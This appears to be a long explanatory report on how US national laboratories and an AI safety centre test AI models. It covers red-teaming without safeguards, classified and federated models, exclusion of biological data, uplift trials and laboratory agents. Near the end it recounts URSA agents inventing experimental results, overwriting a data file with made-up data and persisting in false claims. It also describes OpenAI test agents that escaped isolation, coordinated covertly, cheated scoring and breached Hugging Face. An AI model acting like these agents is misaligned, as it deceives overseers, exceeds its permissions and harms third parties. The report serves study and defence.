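The centre reaches DOE's experts through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists DOE and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health among the founding members in November 2024. Members jointly red-team models and develop tests in fields that include nuclear and radiological security. More than 10 agencies were taking part by May 2026. The Department of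 Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) describes a separate agreement under which the laboratories can provide the centre with staff expertise and technical capacity.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release, including in classified environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the centre versions with reduced or no safeguards.

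Testers want these unprotected versions because they can't tell how much a model knows when it refuses to answer. Suppose two models each refuse 99 of 100 questions about weapons. With their safeguards removed, one answers five correctly and the other 90. Their safeguards work equally well, but getting past them is far more dangerous with the second model. The unprotected version helps testers estimate uplift (U) in the earlier formula for expected harm, and the protected version helps them estimate how often the safeguards fail (S). The unprotected version also shows what someone who stole the weights could learn from the model.

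Testers then restore the safeguards and try to get past them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the American centre and its British counterpart model versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could develop an attack on an easier version and refine it against harder ones. The unprotected version also helped them score how harmful an output was. If an attack gets an answer from the protected model but that answer is much less useful than the unprotected model's, the safeguard has still reduced the risk somewhat.

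The copy of the model without safeguards is the most dangerous version, so the testers have to guard it at least as carefully as the developer does. They also need to repeat both kinds of test when the model or its filters change.

### Less public reporting

The centre's work has become less visible since the May agreements. In June 2026, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments and to take down the announcement of those agreements, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued internally. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but did not disclose the document or its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The National Security Agency, which specializes in electronic spying, has taken a key role in the new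 programme. Its deputy director did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

In November the centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others thought closer ties to the president might bring it more money and influence.

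There are good reasons to keep the answers to nuclear questions secret, but it is less clear why the centre should withhold how many tests it ran, how long its red teams worked, or whether it set a limit in advance and a model exceeded it. These facts would reveal little about weapons and would let outsiders judge how thorough the testing was.

### Models trained on classified data

The weapons laboratories also use AI in classified work. Los Alamos runs OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network and supports research into how plutonium ages, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. When OpenAI announced the partnership in January 2025, it said its researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research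 and nuclear weapon safety*.

Commercial models often do badly on NNSA's specialized questions because the relevant data has never been on the internet. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in an NNSA simulation programme, said that the agency would need to train and retrain models "with our classified datasets". His remarks appear in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, which describes Chandler, a prototype model from Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore.

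The laboratories trained Chandler by federated learning, which lets them build one model without pooling their data:

1. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data.
2. Software sends the updated weights, but not the data, between the sites.
3. It averages the three sets of weights into a single model.
4. Each laboratory takes the averaged model and starts the next round.

*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) lists versions of Meta's Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters as starting points. Carlson describes the data as proprietary, and Hammond spoke of training on classified data as a future need, so the prototype may not contain any classified information yet.

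Little is public about how the laboratories test such models. In *ASC Federated Models*, Sandia National Laboratories promises "a common framework for sharing and evaluating these models" and says the models are for nuclear deterrence work. The accounts of Chandler explain its training method and how well the software ran on large machines. No results on misuse appear to be public, not even a few figures like those for Anthropic's classifier. The laboratories may well have run tests and classified the results, but outsiders cannot tell.

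Independence is a problem here, as it is whenever DOE tests its own models. One weapons laboratory could normally check another's work, but all three helped build Chandler. CAISSI has access to classified settings, but its mandate concerns commercial systems. A cleared team from outside the three laboratories would be a better choice, and could report to Congress in secret if it could not publish.

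Training a model on classified data also brings back technical risk. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (War on the Rocks), NNSA administrator Brandon Williams writes that the Genesis platform will help improve warhead designs, with people still accountable for the decisions. A designer needs to know the model's answers are correct, so such a model needs accuracy tests like those for the stockpile surrogates, in addition to any red-teaming.

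### Insiders, theft and leaks

A classified model has fewer users than Claude, and the government has investigated all of them. This should reduce attempts at misuse, but it does not rule out a spy. Klaus Fuchs worked on the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos and passed their secrets to the Soviet Union. A spy like him today would already know his own field well, so most of the uplift would come from the model's knowledge of other fields.

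Anthropic's classifier would be of little use against such a person, because honest weapons designers also discuss weapons all day. A monitor would need to compare each request with the user's job and flag mismatches, such as a materials specialist who repeatedly asks about another team's electronics. False alarms would remain a problem. If one user in 5,000 is a spy and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, investigators would have to clear about 50 innocent people for every spy. A cleared tester with an account for one project could test both the model and the monitor by trying to extract information about another project.

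Staff with a clearance may see information at that level only if they also need it for their work, a rule known as need-to-know. A system that looks up documents when a user asks a question can enforce this rule by checking the user's permissions for each document, but only if the documents are labelled correctly. OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* reports that classified archives contain decades of inconsistently labelled data. Need-to-know is harder to enforce when a model is trained on the documents, because training mixes what the model learns from all of them into one set of weights, and there is no reliable way to hide part of it from a particular user.

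Federated learning does not remove this problem. Each laboratory's files stay on site, but language models can memorize passages from their training data, and the averaged weights may carry those passages to the other two laboratories. Testers could check for this by planting unique invented sentences in Livermore's data and then trying to extract them from the model at Sandia.

Leaks can also happen without a spy. An engineer might ask the model for background and paste a paragraph into an unclassified report without realizing that one number in it is secret. This counts as an accident under the definition of technical risk, although a foreign government might benefit from it as much as from espionage. A laboratory can guard against such leaks by treating all of the model's output as classified at the highest level of its training data until a qualified reviewer decides otherwise. This is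 safe but slow, and it makes the model less useful.

Theft could do the most damage in a single incident. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief might get a searchable digest of work from three laboratories, though not every document used to train the model, and could search it without monitoring or access limits. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that isolated classified networks are not immune to cyberattack, and that intruders may prefer to go through a company or research partner with weaker defences.

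In June 2026 NNSA opened its first cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information. The cloud, built with Amazon Web Services, links the agency's laboratories, plants and production sites and will host its first Genesis work, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*. Keeping systems isolated limits how much a single spy or someone with a stolen password can reach, though Williams may be right when he argues in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that agencies which isolate themselves will fall behind industry. Before putting a shared model on the new cloud, NNSA should test how much information someone could extract from the model through one compromised account.

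## Biological models

Unlike most knowledge of nuclear weapon design, most biological data is public, and researchers use it to train models that predict the effects of mutations or propose new proteins and stretches of DNA. These models are hard to test for either accidents or misuse, because their output is a sequence that even an expert cannot judge by reading.

### Models that write DNA and proteins

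Many genome models learn to predict the next letter of DNA (A, C, G or T), much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word in a text. The user prompts them with a sequence. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model called Evo parts of well-known microbial genes and let it fill in the rest.

These models can also score an existing sequence. For a sequence of n letters, the score is

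log P = log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the letter at position i after reading the letters before it. To estimate the effect of a mutation, researchers compare the scores of the sequence with and without it. Evolution tends to weed out harmful mutations, so a large drop in the score suggests damage.

A genome model cannot converse with users, so it cannot ask about the purpose of a request or refuse it. A vaccine designer and an attacker could submit the same genetic sequence. The operator of an online service can still block some inputs. For example, the AlphaFold 3 web server does not accept certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*. Such a block does not restrict people who can download a model and run it themselves.

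Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built GenSLMs with partner institutions to track the evolution of the COVID-19 virus. GenSLMs is a family of genome-scale language models that read DNA three letters at a time and have between 25 million and 25 billion parameters, according to *Self Distillation Fine-Tuning of Protein Language Models Improves Versatility in Protein Design* (2025), which used one to design enzymes. The team trained the models on 110 million microbial genes and then on 1.5 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus. *Exascale Workflow Applications and Middleware* (2024) reports that the models accurately identified variants of concern and that the work won a Gordon Bell special prize, a supercomputing award. No results of misuse tests on GenSLMs appear to be public.

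The developers of Evo 2 have published much more about risk. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, built the model with NVIDIA, Stanford University and others. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life. They released its weights, code and training data in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in March 2026.

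### The Johns Hopkins proposal

Developers can still control the training data of a model that cannot refuse requests. When DOE asked for advice on its planned models in 2024, Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed controls on sensitive training data. In *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), they start with the outcome to prevent, a pandemic, then ask which abilities would help someone cause one and which data would give a model those abilities.

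The proposal would leave most biological data open. It would restrict only data that both concerns a pathogen with pandemic potential and describes what makes such a pathogen dangerous. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for access to the restricted data, under conditions meant to prevent both accidents and misuse. The genomes used to train GenSLMs would probably stay open, because a genome alone does not show how dangerous a variant is.

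Hanke and colleagues also want limits on the models themselves:

- DOE should not support a model that is likely to create pandemic-level risks unless a formal review finds that the benefits are greater.
- If DOE approves such a model, it should keep it private and protect it from theft and insiders.
- DOE should withhold the weights and code of any other model that someone could modify to create the same risks.

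The last limit is demanding because testers would have to consider both what a model does now and what it could become after release.

Hanke and colleagues propose four steps for testing. DOE would define the dangerous capabilities, set measurable limits and the consequences of exceeding them, test the model before release, and then apply restrictions in proportion to the results, from identity checks to stopping development. Testers should also consider combinations of systems, such as a design from one model being passed to another model or to an automated laboratory.

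One recommendation is that testers avoid using laboratory experiments to confirm that a model has pandemic-level capabilities and, if they need an experiment, use a safer substitute, such as work with a harmless organism. This is sensible, but it prevents testers from directly checking the designs that worry them most.

Outsiders may also be unsure what a model can do if they cannot see its training data, a problem that *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns about with state-controlled datasets. DOE has large datasets of its own, so it would need to let some independent reviewers see what data a model was trained on.

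### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. They then checked the effect in three ways:

- **Prediction of the sequence.** Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each letter. It equals exp(−log P / n), so a model that guesses evenly among four letters has a perplexity of 4, and one that is always certain and right has a perplexity of 1. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses.
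- **Prediction of mutations.** The model's scores for proteins from human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked.
- **Red-teaming.** Testers tried to get the model to produce proteins from viruses that cause human disease. The results were effectively random.

All three results suggest that the exclusion worked. They show that Evo 2 performs poorly on these viruses, but not how well it would have performed with the excluded data.

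A study from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford University and other institutions provides that comparison for protein models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of the same size with and without viral proteins. They measured how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory results. The table shows how much the correlation rose between the smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 3 billion:

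| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Viral proteins excluded | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Without viral data, the models got 36% of the improvement on viral proteins and 99% of the improvement on other proteins. The 95% interval for the viral result is wide, from 13% to 60%. Excluding viral data had no statistically significant effect on this task in the smaller models.

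The results behind the average differ widely between viruses. The largest model performed clearly worse on the mutation task for only one virus family. The researchers also trained each model only once and tested a single design. A regulator could not conclude from these results that exclusion makes a model perform poorly on every dangerous virus.

The safeguard is also not very durable. Brixi and colleagues warned that later changes to Evo 2 might get around it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), a separate evaluation of Evo 2, found that exclusion can be inadequate as the only defence, though it does not call the method ineffective. Maiwald and colleagues found that the lost performance could largely be recovered at every size they tested. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

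Excluding hazardous data from training seems to work better in language models than in biological models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), language models trained without text on biological threats resisted tampering better than models with safeguards added after training, and they kept their other abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also considers filtering promising but calls protections for open models immature overall.

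A finding by Maiwald and colleagues supports the Johns Hopkins approach. When they left out only some viruses, performance fell mainly on those viruses and changed little on others. Restricting data on a few dangerous pathogens might therefore protect against misuse without much damage to the rest of virology. Restrictions would work best for new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public.

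### Questions, red teams and trials

Removing an ability reduces the risk only if that ability would help someone do harm. Testers can look for evidence of this with knowledge questions, expert red-teaming or controlled trials.

Knowledge questions, such as those in the WMDP benchmark, are cheap and easy to repeat, but a genome model cannot answer them. They also provide much less reassurance about chatbots than they once did. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A low score could once help rule out danger, but models now beat the experts, and a high score does not show whether a user could act on the answers.

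Expert red-teaming works for both chatbots and biological models. A specialist can search for the most worrying output and judge whether it makes sense. But the result depends on the specialist's skill, and a success does not show that a less experienced person could repeat it. For a genome model, the red team usually has to judge the output with other software, which may be wrong.

Controlled trials measure uplift most directly, but they are slower and more expensive. Researchers must also argue that success at a safe substitute task is relevant to the real danger.

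### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, which the first group could also use.

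Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks modelled parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The staff who graded the work did not know who had used AI. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. This difference means very little, because one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

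The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the data in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success, left it unchanged or more than doubled it. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group.

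The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%.

AI didn't help more partly because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents, and novices may not have been able to tell. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. If newer models make fewer such mistakes, they will be more useful to honest beginners and may also help attackers more.

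The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more time, training or skill with AI than the participants did. Hong and colleagues say their estimate should not serve as a worst case.

Results from computer-based tasks are very different. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, contrasts the two studies and suggests that people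 with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and check the answers.

By October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. In a post for METR, a researcher who worked on the earlier trial puts its cost at $1.9 million and notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests are reliable. A company could release a model between trials and tighten its safeguards if the next trial gave a worrying result. The researcher acknowledges that this plan does not work for releases that the developer cannot reverse, such as open weights.

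The trial also does not measure the uplift from models like GenSLMs and Evo 2, because its participants used chatbots. Trained biologists are the most likely to benefit from a genome model, because they can recognize a promising design and know how to test it. METR's post says that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. DOE could help with recruitment, since its laboratories employ many suitable people.

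### Designs that do not work

A more ordinary risk for biologists who intend no harm is that a design looks right but fails. *Agentic AI for trustworthy synthetic microbial genomics* warns that a plausible genome may not be valid. When Evo 2 generated DNA in the style of a small bacterium, nearly 70% of the predicted genes resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for an earlier model. A yeast chromosome it generated had fewer genes than the natural version. These checks were done on a computer, so they do not show whether a cell could live with either sequence.

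Searching for the best design can make the problem worse. Suppose a laboratory generates 1,000 equally poor designs and scores them with software whose random errors have a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring design will be the one with the largest error in its favor, and on average it will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With 100,000 designs, the gap grows to about 4.4 points.

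Brixi and colleagues may have seen something similar when they used several prediction programs to guide the design of DNA with particular properties. The programs' predictions largely agreed when Evo 2 proposed the sequences, but agreed poorly when the proposals were random DNA. The researchers suspect that some of the random sequences scored well because of flaws in the programs. Disagreement between predictors is a useful warning, but agreement proves little if they were all trained on similar data.

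Biological models can also give definite answers far outside their training data. A program called iPHoP predicts which microbe a virus infects, and its developers built it for viruses of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. When they gave it 8,128 viruses of eukaryotes, it wrongly assigned a bacterial or archaeal host to 1,018 of them, according to *An improved dataset for predicting mammal infecting viruses from genetic sequence information*.

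Even within its training domain, a broad model may be less reliable than a specialized one. *Beyond the Black Box* compares programs that predict whether changes in a human gene cause a blood vessel disease. On 39 changes that several programs could score, the smaller version of Evo 2 had an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. AlphaMissense, which is specialized for such predictions, had an AUC of 0.94. The sample is small and covers only one gene, but a doctor would have little reason to rely on Evo 2 alone.

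A laboratory can settle many of these questions by making the protein and measuring its function, stability and toxicity. It should include some designs that the software scored poorly, to find out how many good designs the software rejects. For designs related to dangerous pathogens, though, the Johns Hopkins advice against experiments applies, and the scientists have to accept more uncertainty.

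### What exclusion costs vaccine and surveillance work

Data exclusion reduces misuse by deliberately making a model inaccurate, which creates a technical risk for legitimate virologists. Evo 2 still predicts how a mutation affects a human virus, but Brixi and colleagues found that these predictions had no relation to laboratory results. A public health agency that trusted them could overlook a dangerous variant or spend weeks investigating a harmless one.

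Developers can reduce this risk by stating clearly what they left out. They could also have the software raise an alarm when perplexity is high. High perplexity shows that an exclusion has worked, so the alarm would warn honest users about the exclusion's effects.

The main argument against excluding viruses from training data is that warnings do not restore the ability the model loses. Viruses evolve quickly, and older methods that depend on similarity to known sequences often miss distant relatives. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a model trained on viruses, says that biosafety concerns have helped limit the use of general models in virology. *AI for Biomedicine in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that GenSLMs will support public health measures and vaccine development. Argonne could not have trained GenSLMs on the virus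 they were meant to track if it had followed Evo 2's exclusion rule.

Some developers of virus models also argue that the danger is small. *Protein Set Transformer* points out that only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* argues that its models pose less risk than Evo because they analyse sequences and do not generate new ones. Both arguments have some force, but they come from the models' own developers. A model that only analyses sequences could still help someone choose among designs from another program, which is why Hanke and colleagues want models to be tested in combination.

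Supporters of exclusion can reply that it hinders other research very little. In the protein study, removing viral data left performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and the largest model improved slightly on one task. Most users of a general genome model do not work on human viruses. An open release is also permanent, and a pandemic could do far more harm than a delay in some research.

Exclusion makes a model less accurate for every honest user, while a capable attacker may recover the lost accuracy. This counts against it, but many attackers are less capable, and even an imperfect barrier may stop some of them. Access controls also have drawbacks, since an application process could delay work during an outbreak, and scientists in poorer countries, where some outbreaks begin, might struggle to qualify.

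I think the right choice depends on what the model is for. Excluding sensitive data is reasonable for a general model with open weights, since most users lose little. A model for tracking viruses needs that data, so the developer should control access to the model and approve public health laboratories before an emergency. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that could produce versions for both uses from one training run. It confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer can remove from the public version and keep in the version for trusted users.

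## AI agents in laboratories and on supercomputers

A person usually decides what to do with the text, numbers or genetic sequence a model produces. An agent acts on its own output and uses the result to choose its next step, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone checks them.

### What the laboratories' agents do

URSA is a set of agents from Los Alamos National Laboratory that scientists can combine for different problems. *URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that search the web, summarize papers and debate hypotheses, but the system relies mainly on two others. A planning agent breaks a problem into steps, each with expected outputs and a way to judge success. An execution agent then writes code and runs commands on the computer.

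In the most ambitious demonstration, URSA designed a fuel capsule for a fusion experiment in which lasers compress a small target. The agent ran a physics simulator called Helios and used the predicted neutron yield to choose the next design. It found near-optimal designs in fewer than 10 simulations. A standard statistical search needed at least 47 to do about as well, although the team ran each method only a few times.

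Argonne's ChemGraph automates simulations of atoms and molecules. A language model turns a chemist's request into a series of calculations, and faster machine-learning models carry out many of them. Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli (2025), in *ChemGraph*, tested it on 13 tasks. Small language models did well on simple workflows, and splitting a complex job among several agents sometimes let these models match or beat GPT-4o. The tasks test whether the agent can do the chemistry, but not what else it might do to the computer while it works. *Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (2026) extends the multi-agent approach to one of Argonne's shared supercomputers.

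More of this work now runs on shared infrastructure. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne Launches First Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science* describes a service that runs language models on the laboratory's own computers for ChemGraph, Genesis Mission teams and users from several other laboratories. The Genesis platform offers simulation agents and tools that DOE built for the model context protocol, a standard way to connect language models to other software. Users can add their own tools, and both laboratories and private businesses can sign in, according to FedScoop. An agent at one institution may therefore call a tool written at another, using data from a third.

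### URSA's failures

Grosskopf and colleagues published several of URSA's failures. In one, they asked it to find alloys that stay tough at very low temperatures. The planning agent proposed melting batches of 5 to 50 kg, welding samples and testing them in the cold. URSA cannot perform physical experiments, but the execution agent reported that it had done all this and that the welds were excellent. It kept claiming so even after the researchers repeatedly told it that it could not have done the work.

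In another case, the software connecting URSA to Helios was faulty. The agent noted that it could not run the simulator, then wrote a summary with an invented optimal design and a plausible graph of its progress. In a third case, the agent hit an error while reading a data file and replaced the file with made-up data in the right format. The researchers had a backup. The agent also installed an older version of a widely used software package instead of correcting its own code.

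The invented results are hallucinations, a familiar problem that long tasks make worse. If each step has a 1% chance of an undetected error, the chance of at least one error in 100 independent steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and every later step may build on that error. Overwriting the file is a different kind of failure, because the agent got past an obstacle in a way nobody had authorized. An accuracy test would not detect this if the final graph looked right.

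URSA used a language model to check whether each command was safe before running it. But under the published instructions, the model was to assume that commands running Python or Julia programs were safe, because the files came "from a trusted source". The agent itself writes many of those files, so a program that deletes a directory could pass the check even though a direct command to delete it might not.

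Grosskopf and colleagues recommend running such agents away from important data and giving their accounts only the permissions they need. They also recommend keeping a log of the agents' actions that does not depend on the language model. With such a log, a scientist could have seen at once that Helios never ran.

### One experiment, from plan to instrument

Automated laboratories run the same loop on physical equipment. GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* reports that the National Science Foundation committed $380 million to 20 AI-enabled autonomous laboratory sites in July 2026. DOE had already committed more than $320 million to AI models, robotics and autonomous laboratories.

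*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a real experiment in which an agent looked for the best oxidant for a chemical reaction and the best amount to use. It went roughly like this:

1. Researchers set limits on the series of measurements, approved it and switched it on.
2. The agent chose a measurement within those limits and requested it.
3. Laboratory software checked the request and logged it.
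4. The instrument separated the sample into its components and measured them.
5. The results went into the experiment database.
6. The agent interpreted them, flagged samples that had not transferred properly, and chose the next measurement.

The agent could not reach the instrument directly or change its own limits. It identified the best oxidant and amount, and a separate analysis of the measurements produced the same ranking.

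Someone can delete a bad request before step 4, but from then on a mistake has physical effects. It uses up the sample, and in other experiments it could overheat a vessel or cause two chemicals to react. The worst outcome in this experiment was probably a wasted sample, because the agent chose only measurements. The researchers want to extend the method to sample preparation, where a wrong choice could mix incompatible substances.

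A mistake spreads at step 5. If URSA's imaginary welds had gone into a shared database, another team might have designed a part around them or trained a model on them. On a supercomputer the spread can start earlier, because users share storage, software and a queue for computing time. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe an attacker who submits a malformed protein file that sets off an enormous calculation and blocks other people's research. An agent that keeps resubmitting a failed job could have the same effect without an attacker.

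### LabSafety Bench

A laboratory assistant should at least recognize a dangerous procedure. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LabSafety Bench*, test this with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios, covering biology, chemistry and physics. The team drew on textbooks and official safety guidance, used GPT-4o to draft questions, and had experts check them. For each scenario, a model must list the hazards or predict what a particular unsafe action would cause. A later version of the paper gives results for 19 models:

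| Part of the test | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text | GPT-4o | 87% |
| Multiple choice, with images | GPT-4o | 85% |
| Predicting consequences | DeepSeek-R1 | 86% |
| Identifying hazards | GPT-4o-mini | 68% |

The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do much better. The gap between the parts is more informative than the scores. In a multiple-choice question, the danger is already identified, and the model only has to recognize the right response among four options. In a real laboratory, the hard part is often noticing that there is a problem.

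In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o listed the risk of fire in several forms but left out burns from hot containers and the harm from breathing the vapour. Models averaged 70% at naming common hazards but 53% at spotting improper operation, which a supervisor would most want an agent to notice. On the multiple-choice questions, even the best models were weaker on radiation, physical hazards, equipment and electricity, all of which matter at a national laboratory.

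A model can also raise its hazard score by listing more hazards. GPT-4o-mini came first partly because it wrote more, and it fell behind GPT-4o once Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards. Letting models look up safety documents did not reliably help, and it made several leading models worse, perhaps because general advice distracted them from the details of the scenario. Training a small model on part of the benchmark raised its scores by 5 to 10 percentage points.

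Even the scenarios test only what a model writes. A model could list every hazard of heating toluene and then, as an agent, send the command to heat it. To test an agent, the laboratory would have to put the hazard into a simulated experiment and record what the agent does.

### Hazard analysis, hard limits and approval

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on self-driving laboratories (SDLs), argues that a language model can write a fluent protocol without the sense of physical danger that people gain from training and experience. Traditional laboratory safety also assumes that somebody is in the room. Engineers already have safeguards for equipment that can't recognize a dangerous command, and most of these safeguards work regardless of why the command was given.

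Safety teams usually begin with a hazard analysis. In one common method, the team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if each quantity were too high, too low, missing or late. If a heater gets too hot, for example, the liquid might boil and burst the vessel, so the team would add a pressure valve or a cut-off. If an AI agent controls the equipment, the team should also ask what would happen if it sent a command twice or to the wrong vessel. The method covers only hazards that someone on the team thinks of.

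The next step is to turn the findings into hard limits. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) encodes container volumes, stirring speeds, clearances and lists of incompatible chemicals as rules, and software checks each run against them in a simulated copy of the laboratory before it starts. The rules need to cover the state of the equipment as well as single commands, because adding 10 ml to an empty 15 ml vial is safe but adding another 10 ml causes a spill. The simulated copy can be wrong, for example if it records a failed transfer as successful.

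A limit is of little use if the agent can change it. In *PUDA* (2026), an agent can choose commands and settings but cannot rewrite the hardware-control code during an experiment. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) puts a filter between an agent and equipment that traps single ions. The designers expected honest mistakes and misleading text in logs, but the filter does not rely on the agent's cooperation, and they also tested it with an adversarial agent. The incidents of 2026 show why other laboratories should test with an adversarial agent too.

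Trials can proceed in stages, much as the National Academies recommended for grid and fusion controllers. The agent might work first in simulation, then with water in place of reagents, then with small quantities of reagents while a person watches.

Human approval is the most familiar safeguard and probably the easiest to overrate. If an agent sends 500 requests a day and each takes a minute to check, one person would need more than eight hours to check them all. It makes more sense to approve a whole series within limits, as in the oxidant experiment, or to require approval only before an instrument moves, heats up or uses a sample, which *PUDA* allows. *PUDA* also lets the agent explain the action it wants to take. A reviewer should check the actual command too, because URSA's accounts of its own work were sometimes false.

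### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious incidents so far happened at companies, in tests of cyber skills. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used flaws in a shared internal service to leave messages for each other and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model.

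*How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, by Shivam, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. Many believed the tasks were impossible, so they looked for answers elsewhere or for ways to fool the scoring system. Some already had the correct answer but thought the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the extra break-ins could not have raised their scores.

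Hugging Face suffered most of the harm outside OpenAI. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also gained control of a computing cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

Signs had appeared earlier. The first message dates from 12 May, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

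OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test systems and paused some training. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

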